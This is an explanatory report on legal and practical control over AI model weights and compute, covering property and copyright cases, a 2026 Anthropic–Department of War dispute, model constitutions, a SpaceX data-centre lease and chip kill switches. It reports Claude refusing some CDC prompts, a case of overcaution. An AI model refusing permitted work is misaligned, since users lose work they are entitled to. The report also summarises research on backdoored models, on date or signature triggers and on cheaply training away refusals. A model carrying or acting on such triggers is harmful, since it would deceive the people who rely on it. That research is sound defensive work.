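Contracts can fill many of these gaps. Two companies can agree who may copy the weights, who owns a retrained version and when each must delete its files, and a court can enforce those promises whether or not the weights are anyone's property. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If copyright doesn't protect weights, the licence on a freely downloadable model may not bind someone who got the file from a friend and never accepted the terms.

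Buyers may need a licence even when they have the files. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes how the US military learned this through buying aircraft. A 2006 government report found that the military had bought planes such as the C-17 and the F-22 without all the technical data rights it needed to maintain them as it wished. In August 2025 the Defense Department published a guide to help its officials obtain the rights to modify and upgrade AI systems.

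A contract can also govern what happens during a dispute. Trope notes that standard US defence contracts require a supplier to keep working until a dispute is resolved, while commercial contracts rarely do. A supplier with this duty that stops work in protest may be in breach even if its complaint was justified.

### Can anyone possess a file?

Someone who takes another person's chip is liable for conversion, the civil wrong of treating someone else's goods as one's own. English courts do not extend conversion to information. In Your Response v Datateam (2014), Your Response, which managed a subscriber database for the magazine publisher Datateam, refused to hand over the data until Datateam paid its bills. It claimed a lien, the right that lets a mechanic keep a customer's car until the customer pays (CMS, *Tangible vs intangible*).

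The Court of Appeal rejected Your Response's claim to a lien over an electronic database. A lien depends on possession, and the judges held that nobody can possess an electronic database. Your Response had practical control over the information because it could give or refuse Datateam access, but the judges thought possession required physical control of a physical object. They saw a powerful case for changing the law but left this to Parliament, according to Mondaq's *Intangible property, such as electronic databases, may not be subject to liens*.

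Gowling WLG's *I want my data back* concludes that a company hosting a customer's data has no automatic right to withhold it over unpaid fees. In England, a cloud company therefore could not claim a lien over a developer's weights, though the contract might let it suspend the service. The company would still own the disks, and in practice it could refuse to hand over the files until a court intervened.

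Other courts have been more willing to treat files as property. In Thyroff v Nationwide (2007), an insurance agent lost access to his electronic records when Nationwide took back the computers it had leased to him. New York's highest court held that he could sue for conversion. New Zealand's Supreme Court held in Dixon v R (2015) that digital files are property under a criminal statute. But US courts have often refused to find conversion when the owner still has the information, as a developer does after someone copies its weights.

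Hacking laws punish unauthorised access to computers, which avoids the question of property. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets some victims sue. But the Supreme Court held in Van Buren v United States (2021) that a person does not break this law by misusing files they were entitled to open. An engineer with permission to read the weights might therefore not be liable under the Act for misusing them, but would still be subject to trade-secret law.

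### Control as the digital counterpart of possession

Lawmakers have since tried to extend the rules for goods to some digital assets, mainly because people wanted to own cryptocurrency and borrow against it. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules of private law, published its Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law in 2023. The Principles are non-binding advice to governments. They apply to electronic records that someone can control, and control plays much of the role that possession plays for goods.

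To have control under the Principles, a person must be able to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the asset. That person alone must be able to keep others from that benefit and to transfer these abilities. The system must also let the person show that they have these abilities. Article 12 of the UCC, which the code's drafters added in 2022 and most US states have enacted, uses a very similar test. Both tests allow people to share control by agreement.

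The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 does not mention control. English law traditionally recognised only two kinds of personal property: things people can physically possess, and rights they can enforce in court, such as debts. Under the Act, a thing can be property even if it is neither. Judges must decide which things qualify and what counts as holding them. The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, thought that such assets should be rival, meaning that one person's use limits what others can do with them at the same time. Chips are rival, but ordinary files generally are not.

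The table applies the UNIDROIT test to a bitcoin and to a model's weights, before and after a theft.

| What the holder must be able to do | Bitcoin with one key holder | Weights with only one usable copy | Weights after a thief has copied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy the benefit | Yes | Yes, with enough chips | Yes, but so can the thief |
| Keep everyone else out | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transfer that power to a buyer | Yes, and the shared ledger records it | Only by keeping no copy, which the buyer cannot check | No |
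| Show that they have these powers | Yes, by signing with the key | They can show that they have a copy, but not that it is the only one | No |

Weights therefore come closest to qualifying while they are secure and undisputed. After a theft, neither the owner nor the thief has control in the legal sense. A developer could create a digital token that represents the weights and that only one party can control at a time. But under the UNIDROIT rules, whether owning a token gives any right to what it represents depends on each country's other laws, and a thief could run the model without the token.

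Developers might not even want Article 12 to cover weights. If a buyer pays for an asset the article covers and takes control of it without notice of anyone else's claim, the buyer takes it free of earlier property claims, much like an honest buyer of stolen art in Italy. This rule makes cryptocurrency easier to trade, but it could help a thief launder a stolen model.

### Do weights contain copies of other people's work?

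A developer that proves its right to the weights may still face claims from the people whose work it used to train them. In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions, within a week of each other, on whether weights contain copies of that work.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because it could not show that any training took place in Britain (Mondaq, *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*). It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible file could be such a copy, and that making the weights available for people in Britain to download counted as importing them (Paul, Weiss, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). But she found that the weights held only patterns learnt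 from the images and "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

A week later a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The judges concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025). They did not think they needed to know how the memorisation worked. German law has an exception for analysing text and data, but *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court held it covered only preparing the training data, not the copies inside the model.

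These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a model may have memorised a famous lyric word for word without having stored any particular photograph. Whether a model contains a work could therefore differ between models, or even between songs. In July 2026, the same Munich judges ruled against the music generator Suno after comparing its output with six songs. They found that two versions of its model contained the songs and noted that the models were on servers in Germany, according to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, a reprint of the court's press release.

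None of this is settled. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Smith allowed Getty to appeal because the point was "both novel and important". The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. OpenAI has also appealed, arguing that the Munich court misunderstood how models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). The Suno ruling was not final when the court announced it.

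The EU's Court of Justice may not soon decide whether model weights are copies of the works used in training. In its first case on generative AI, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google, the court's adviser Maciej Szpunar recommended leaving the questions about training unanswered because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. But he thought the EU's text-and-data exception generally allows training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. In the United States, the judge in Kadrey v Meta, a 2025 case brought by book authors, did not analyse whether weights are copies, Taylor Wessing notes.

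These cases could reduce what the winner of an ownership dispute gets, although they do not decide who owns a model. If the Munich view prevails, putting the weights on a German server may infringe the songwriters' rights, whoever trained the model. German law also lets copyright owners demand the destruction of unlawful copies, unless that would be disproportionate.

### What a court could decide today

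A court with jurisdiction over both parties could already decide most disputes about chips, including whether a lease has ended, whether a lender may repossess and whether a buyer must return stolen hardware. For weights, it could enforce a contract, order a thief to stop using secret weights, and extend that order to a company that knew of the theft. An English court would also reject a hosting company's claim to a lien over the weights.

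No country has settled whether weights are property in their own right or whether the developer has copyright in them. It is also unclear who owns a model that someone has improved by retraining stolen weights. Some legal systems let a person who makes a new thing from another's materials keep it and pay compensation, but judges developed those rules for physical goods, such as wine made from someone else's grapes.

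The law is least helpful in disputes where nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose two companies train a model together, each lawfully keeps a copy, and their contract does not cover a split. Trade-secret law gives neither company a clear way to stop the other from using its copy, and hacking law does not apply. A court might find an implied promise in their dealings, but otherwise each company could probably keep its copy.

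## Who controls a model once it runs on the customer's machines?

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War had a dispute over Claude. They disagreed about whether a developer may restrict a model that runs on its customer's systems, and whether training the model gives the developer some control over those systems. The dispute arose even though nobody had stolen anything and their contract covered the uses in question.

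### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

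In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department demanded a term letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. The department objected to a supplier adding its own limits to those in the law.

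The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or possibly compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. The California court later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

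Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

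### What Anthropic could do after delivery

The department's case began with a fear of remote interference. In his assessment, a four-page memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called such interference "reasonably likely".

Anthropic responded with declarations from two executives, and the department offered no evidence against them. The declarations established that Anthropic has no access to a delivered copy or to the department's prompts, and that a delivered model does not change or degrade by itself. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, whereas Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. An officer could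 therefore break the usage policy without Anthropic finding out. If Anthropic did find out, it could only complain, sue or withhold future models.

In his next declaration, a week later, Michael no longer mentioned a shutdown in mid-operation. The department eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by training a hidden fault into it before delivery. This made the case about what a developer can do through training alone, rather than about remote shutdown, which is a real problem with some hardware.

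### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because one of the statutes sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Its other challenge went to Judge Rita Lin in California.

Lin set aside the first designation on 27 August 2026. The statute behind the designation concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the statute covers covert acts and hacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would plant a fault. The department decides when to install a new model, and it had offered no evidence that its own tests would miss a fault. Lin also held that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising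 it in public, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The department remained free to buy from another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act's definition is wider and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate its use.

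Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic openly trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude. Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than just a risk, RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

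| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Whether it requires hostile intent | Yes | No |
| How the court saw Anthropic's restrictions | Contract terms that it stated openly | Changes to how the product works |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
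| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because she was applying a different statute. The different statutes explain why the courts defined a supply chain risk differently, but not why they reached different conclusions about the government's motives for two designations it made on the same day.

The majority and Lin also drew different lessons from the same events. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin discussed one such case, in which Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had been using the commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

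The majority also relied on a disagreement about Claude's use in an overseas military operation. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The majority thought the episode had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier, nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had assured the department that the company did not object.

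The Washington ruling matters more in practice. It lets the department keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, although other agencies may still buy it. Anthropic needed to defeat both designations, while the government "only had to win once", in the words of Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

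Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its summary states that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition, but it evidently omits a "not", since the majority thought Anthropic met it. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while the other two judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are. One of them, Neomi Rao, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

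The government's best argument is that an army has to know what its tools will do. A supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage, according to the brief described in America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. This is a good reason not to buy Claude but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security risk, because the department could have stopped buying it under ordinary purchasing rules, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The department replied that those rules would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Lin found that they appeared to cover subcontractors too.

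Anthropic's best argument is that the majority's reading has no obvious limit. Every software company decides what its product does. If arranging a product's functions counts as manipulating it, designing a firewall to block certain traffic might count too. The Act requires the department to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But these limits offer little protection if judges defer heavily to those findings.

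On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that a law against hostile foreign actors now presumptively applies to every government contractor, that Hegseth skipped the notice the Act requires, and that the court ignored evidence of retaliation. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the petition. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they warned no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

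The government asked the D.C. Circuit on 18 November to deny rehearing in Anthropic's suit, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later. Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

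### Is training a form of control?

Anthropic has no de facto control over a copy it has delivered. If it decided tomorrow that Claude should no longer help plan air strikes, the copies already on the department's systems would go on helping as before. Anthropic's training shapes how those copies behave, but the department can test that behaviour before paying, and Anthropic cannot change it after delivery.

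The comparison works well for restrictions that the developer discloses. The department's testers give Claude prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. If they know that Anthropic has trained the model to refuse a certain kind of request, they can try such requests and reject the model if it fails.

Testing is much less reliable at finding faults that nobody has disclosed. If a fault shows up in one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Getting that chance below 5 per cent takes about three million prompts.

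A developer could deliberately make a fault even harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A customer who tested such a model only with the year 2023 would have missed the security holes.

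Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They showed how a dishonest trainer could make a model check every input for a valid digital signature and misbehave only when it finds one. Testers without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, so no practical number of test prompts would expose the fault. Inspecting the model's internals might reveal it, although the paper describes some simpler types of model where even that fails.

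A hidden trigger of this kind would give a developer control over machines it can't reach. The developer would only have to place the trigger somewhere the model will read it, such as a web page. If the trigger were a date, the developer wouldn't have to deliver it at all. But nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic planted such a trigger, and any developer could plant one. The department conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

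The harder cases are refusals that come from a model's general principles rather than from a disclosed rule or a hidden trigger. Anthropic trains Claude on principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy, and nobody can list in advance every request that such a model will decline. This unpredictability supports the majority's worry about reliability. It does not show that Anthropic controls the model, because Anthropic cannot fully predict these refusals either and cannot reverse them once the model is on the department's systems.

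Buyers can protect themselves against much of this by contract. They can agree with the developer on a set of tasks that the model must complete before they accept it, require the developer to disclose every restriction it knows of, and retain the right to keep using the old version. If both sides settle the tests before they see the model, they have a shared standard for deciding whether it is fit for use. Hidden triggers remain a risk, and the buyer has to either trust the developer or find some way to inspect how it trained the model.

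Training gives a developer more power over later versions. Each new version of Claude is trained separately, so a customer that wants the improvements must accept any restrictions that come with them. The department can reject the new version, but then it must keep an older, weaker model or switch suppliers.

### Rules for a model whose controllers are in dispute

Developers also train their models to follow rules about whose instructions count. In a constitution published in January 2026 and used in training, Anthropic tells Claude to give the most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses that build products on Claude, and then to users, though this is not a strict ranking. If these parties disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic's reason is that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that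 it has special wisdom.

The constitution also says that Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even in these cases, Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained. If Anthropic has succeeded in training Claude to behave this way, a stolen copy would refuse to help the thief but would not act against them.

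Under a separate rule, Claude should refuse to help any person or group seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the group is using fair methods such as elections or fraud and force, whether courts and the press can hold it to account, and whether it acts openly. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so Claude Gov might not follow every one of these rules.

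OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which sets out what the company calls a chain of command. In the December 2025 version, root rules rank highest. They come only from the Spec, and no message can override them. Below them are system-level rules, which OpenAI sets, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then those from users, and finally default guidelines that any of these can change. If a shop limits its chatbot to questions about its products and a customer asks for help with homework, the shop's instruction therefore prevails. Text that the model finds on a web page or receives from a tool has no authority by default.

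But this order depends partly on where a message arrives. OpenAI decides who can write system messages on its own servers, but a thief running a stolen copy could write them too. Only the root rules would limit the thief, and only as far as the model had learned them in training. The December 2025 version has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule on stolen weights.

Such rules can settle conflicts between people who already accept the developer's authority. A business and its customers can look up in advance which instruction the model will follow, and a contract can refer to the published text. But a rival claimant to the model has no reason to accept rules that put the developer first and that the developer wrote and can change on its own. A government that took the weights under its own law would not consider that theft. If another government recognised the developer's claim, the constitution's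 appeal to current laws would not determine which government's laws apply.

A model also has no reliable way to find out who is in charge, because it depends largely on the text and files that people give it. A thief can keep quiet about the theft or forge evidence that the developer sold the weights. An enemy could also feed false evidence of theft to a model that its owner holds lawfully, hoping to make it stop working. The constitution's call for strong evidence is meant to limit this risk. A military customer might still see the rule as the kind of risk the Department of War complained about, and on the D.C. Circuit's reading, training the rule into Claude would presumably count as manipulating the model.

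Anyone who holds a model's weights can try to train away its rules. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used one graphics chip and less than $200 to retrain the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to about 1 per cent on the tests they used. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues largely switched off refusals in 13 open models by removing a single pattern from each model's internal activity. More deeply trained rules may be harder to remove, but a state or company able to steal a leading model could probably afford to try.

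The rules are also unclear when a developer's leaders disagree about who controls it. The constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official processes, but in a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023, the directors and the executives might each claim to represent the company. A court or arbitrator could decide between them, and the winner could prove its authority to the model with a signed order if the developer had trained the model to recognise the right key. But a losing side that still held the weights could retrain its copy to accept a different key.

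## Who controls computers that someone else can switch off?

Anthropic cannot switch off a copy of Claude that it has delivered to the US military. But Anthropic rents many of the chips it uses to run Claude, and their owners can switch them off. Since May 2026, one of its largest suppliers of rented chips has been SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, also runs a competing AI business.

### The Colossus lease

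On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips. Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX had bought in February, built the centre in 2024 to train its chatbot, Grok. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that Grok never had enough users to fill it. Anthropic had more users than it had capacity for, and Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year but was growing at an annual rate of 80-fold.

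Musk then posted on X that SpaceX reserved the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) noted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the formal announcement did not include this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

Accounts of how long the lease lasts also differ. In its first public filing, on 20 May, SpaceX said that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The full term would bring in nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Eight days later, Musk wrote that SpaceX had agreed to only 180 days, with 90 days' notice after that. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back, The Standard reported.

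SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, added an initial three-month period before either side could give notice. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the shortest possible lease. Taken literally, his description would mean a lease of at least 270 days.

The companies have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic disclosed in its own prospectus on 26 October that it would pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion into 2029. The payments would be about $3.1 billion a month once Anthropic had all the capacity, which it expected in December. Neither company can cancel one of the two agreements until January 2027, or the other until March 2027.

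| Account of the terms | When either side may give notice | Earliest possible end |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's filing, 20 May | At any time | August 2026 |
| Musk's post, 28 May | After 180 days | About February 2027, or November 2026 if the notice can run within the 180 days |
| SpaceX's amended filing, 3 June | After three months | November 2026 |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | From January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other | April 2027 for one; late May or June 2027 for the other |

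In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X, suggesting that the lease would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. As of 17 November nobody had reported a cancellation notice, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

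### Musk's condition as a rule

From early 2027 SpaceX can end the lease on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. A right to reclaim the chips over harm to humanity would therefore add to SpaceX's power only if it let the company act sooner. If the contract contains such a right in the words Musk used, it is a very poor rule for settling a dispute.

Musk did not define harm. The term could cover a Claude model that helped someone make a biological weapon, but also one that put clerks out of work or helped an army choose targets. His opinion of Anthropic has changed quickly. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts that in February he called Claude "misanthropic and evil" and accused it of hating several groups, including whites, Asians and men. By May he had met Anthropic's senior staff and said he was impressed.

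He also did not say who would decide. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk himself would, and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Few people at SpaceX could overrule him, because the company expected him to hold about 82 per cent of the votes after its stock-market listing. He would be judging a competitor of Grok, and SpaceX could use the reclaimed chips to train Grok's next version.

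It is unclear what evidence he would need. A landlord can measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, but these reveal little about what people ask Claude to do. SpaceX might have to rely on news reports or Anthropic's publications. A landlord looking for a pretext could quote Anthropic's prospectus. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the prospectus warns that AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse them or let them act with too much autonomy.

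Musk mentioned no appeal, so Anthropic would have to go to court. SpaceX could cut off access within minutes. A US judge can issue an emergency order in days, sometimes hours. To get one, Anthropic would normally have to show that it was likely to win and that money could not make up for the harm. A full decision takes much longer. In Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, Judge Lin set aside the first designation almost six months after Hegseth made it.

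SpaceX's main reason to leave the chips on is the rent, which will be about $100 million a day at the full rate. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two companies now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. But *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes correspondence from June in which SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the Anthropic agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". If that is true, switching Anthropic off would cost SpaceX little. However, SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, because it was arguing that it did not have to publish the contracts.

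Anthropic would keep its models, which it owns under the agreements, but would need other chips to run them. It has warned investors that its other sites might not make up for the loss of a large one, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are safer. Infobae reports that most of them can be cancelled only if one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. In return, Anthropic has to pay for that capacity even if it does not use it.

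### Controlling a chip after selling it

SpaceX owns the building and can turn off the power. A chip maker that has sold its chips, or a government that has allowed their export, needs another way to control them. Engineers have proposed three: checking where a chip is, making it depend on a licence that someone must keep renewing, and sending it a command to stop.

A location check adds a timing test to attestation. A trusted server, in Singapore for example, measures how long the chip takes to sign and return a random number. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, nearly 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds. Its owner could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but could make it seem closer only if someone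 extracted the chip's private key and put it in a device near the server. The check cannot stop a chip, but it could give inspectors evidence.

A renewable licence works more like a prepaid electricity meter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block generates a random number, and the licence issuer signs a message containing that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the chip at the factory, then grants an allowance of computation. It counts the allowance down as the chip works, and at zero it shuts off circuits that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

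A chip with remote disabling runs until it receives a signed command to stop. Something similar already exists for chip-making equipment. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely shut down its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

These tools fail in different ways, which matters to the owner as well as to whoever holds the power.

| What happens | Location check | Renewable licence | Remote disabling |
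|---|---|---|---|
| The owner disconnects the chip from the internet | The checker no longer knows where it is | It stops when the allowance runs out, unless the owner brings in a new licence by hand | It keeps working, because the command cannot arrive |
| The controller loses its key or goes out of business | Checks may end, but the chip keeps working | Every chip eventually stops | Nobody can stop the chips |
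| A thief copies the key | With the chip's own key, the thief can fake that chip's location | With the issuer's key, the thief can keep any chip running | With the controller's key, the thief can stop any chip within reach |

A licence is therefore the strongest of the three against an uncooperative owner. It is also the most dangerous for owners who follow the rules, because a war, the issuer's bankruptcy or a cyberattack on the issuer could stop their chips.

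No government could rely on such licences yet. Ansari says chips that meter their own computation still require research and development, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to build and another four years to become widespread. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its makers designed those counters to find faults, and someone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. The counters might be good enough for a cloud company that cooperates with its regulator, but a state that wanted to cheat would probably get round them.

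### NVIDIA's problem in China

Even the suggestion of such controls can damage trust. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had weakened so that it could sell it in China under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

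NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors for controlling them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued against adding any. He wrote that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw, beyond the owner's control, that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project that would have let officials decrypt phone calls. Researchers found security weaknesses in it.

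Reber was right that a switch makes a tempting target, since a single stolen key might disable chips in thousands of hospitals and banks. But this objection does not apply to a location check, which cannot turn anything off. NVIDIA also had a commercial motive to oppose any control that Washington required, because it would make the company's chips harder to sell in China. Chinese buyers had no practical way to confirm NVIDIA's denial, because they would have had to examine tens of billions of transistors and the company's secret software. In the following weeks the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

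In the United States, most of the effort has gone into location checks. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips for export to have them within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they learned a chip had been diverted. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks in July 2025.

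Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built its own software to estimate which country a chip is in, partly from the delay in the chip's communication with NVIDIA's servers. Customers can choose whether to install it, so it may help an honest data centre keep track of its stock, but smugglers will not install it. NVIDIA stressed that the software does not allow the company to control the chips.

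### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A dispute in India in July 2025 showed how quickly a supplier can cut off a customer in another country. Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in Gujarat, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of it. On 18 July the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. Four days later Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara's staff from services that included Outlook email and Teams.

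Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and announced the case on 28 July. It said Microsoft had acted without notice and was denying it access to its own data, although Nayara had paid for its licences in full. It also argued that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff. On 30 July, before the court had ruled, Microsoft restored the services and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running.

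The lawsuit may have helped, but Microsoft did not explain why it changed its mind, and the publicity or the talks with the EU could have mattered as much. Nayara was also fortunate that Microsoft has offices, staff and many customers in India, so an Indian judge could have put pressure on it. A company that issued chip licences from abroad and had no business in India could have ignored the court.

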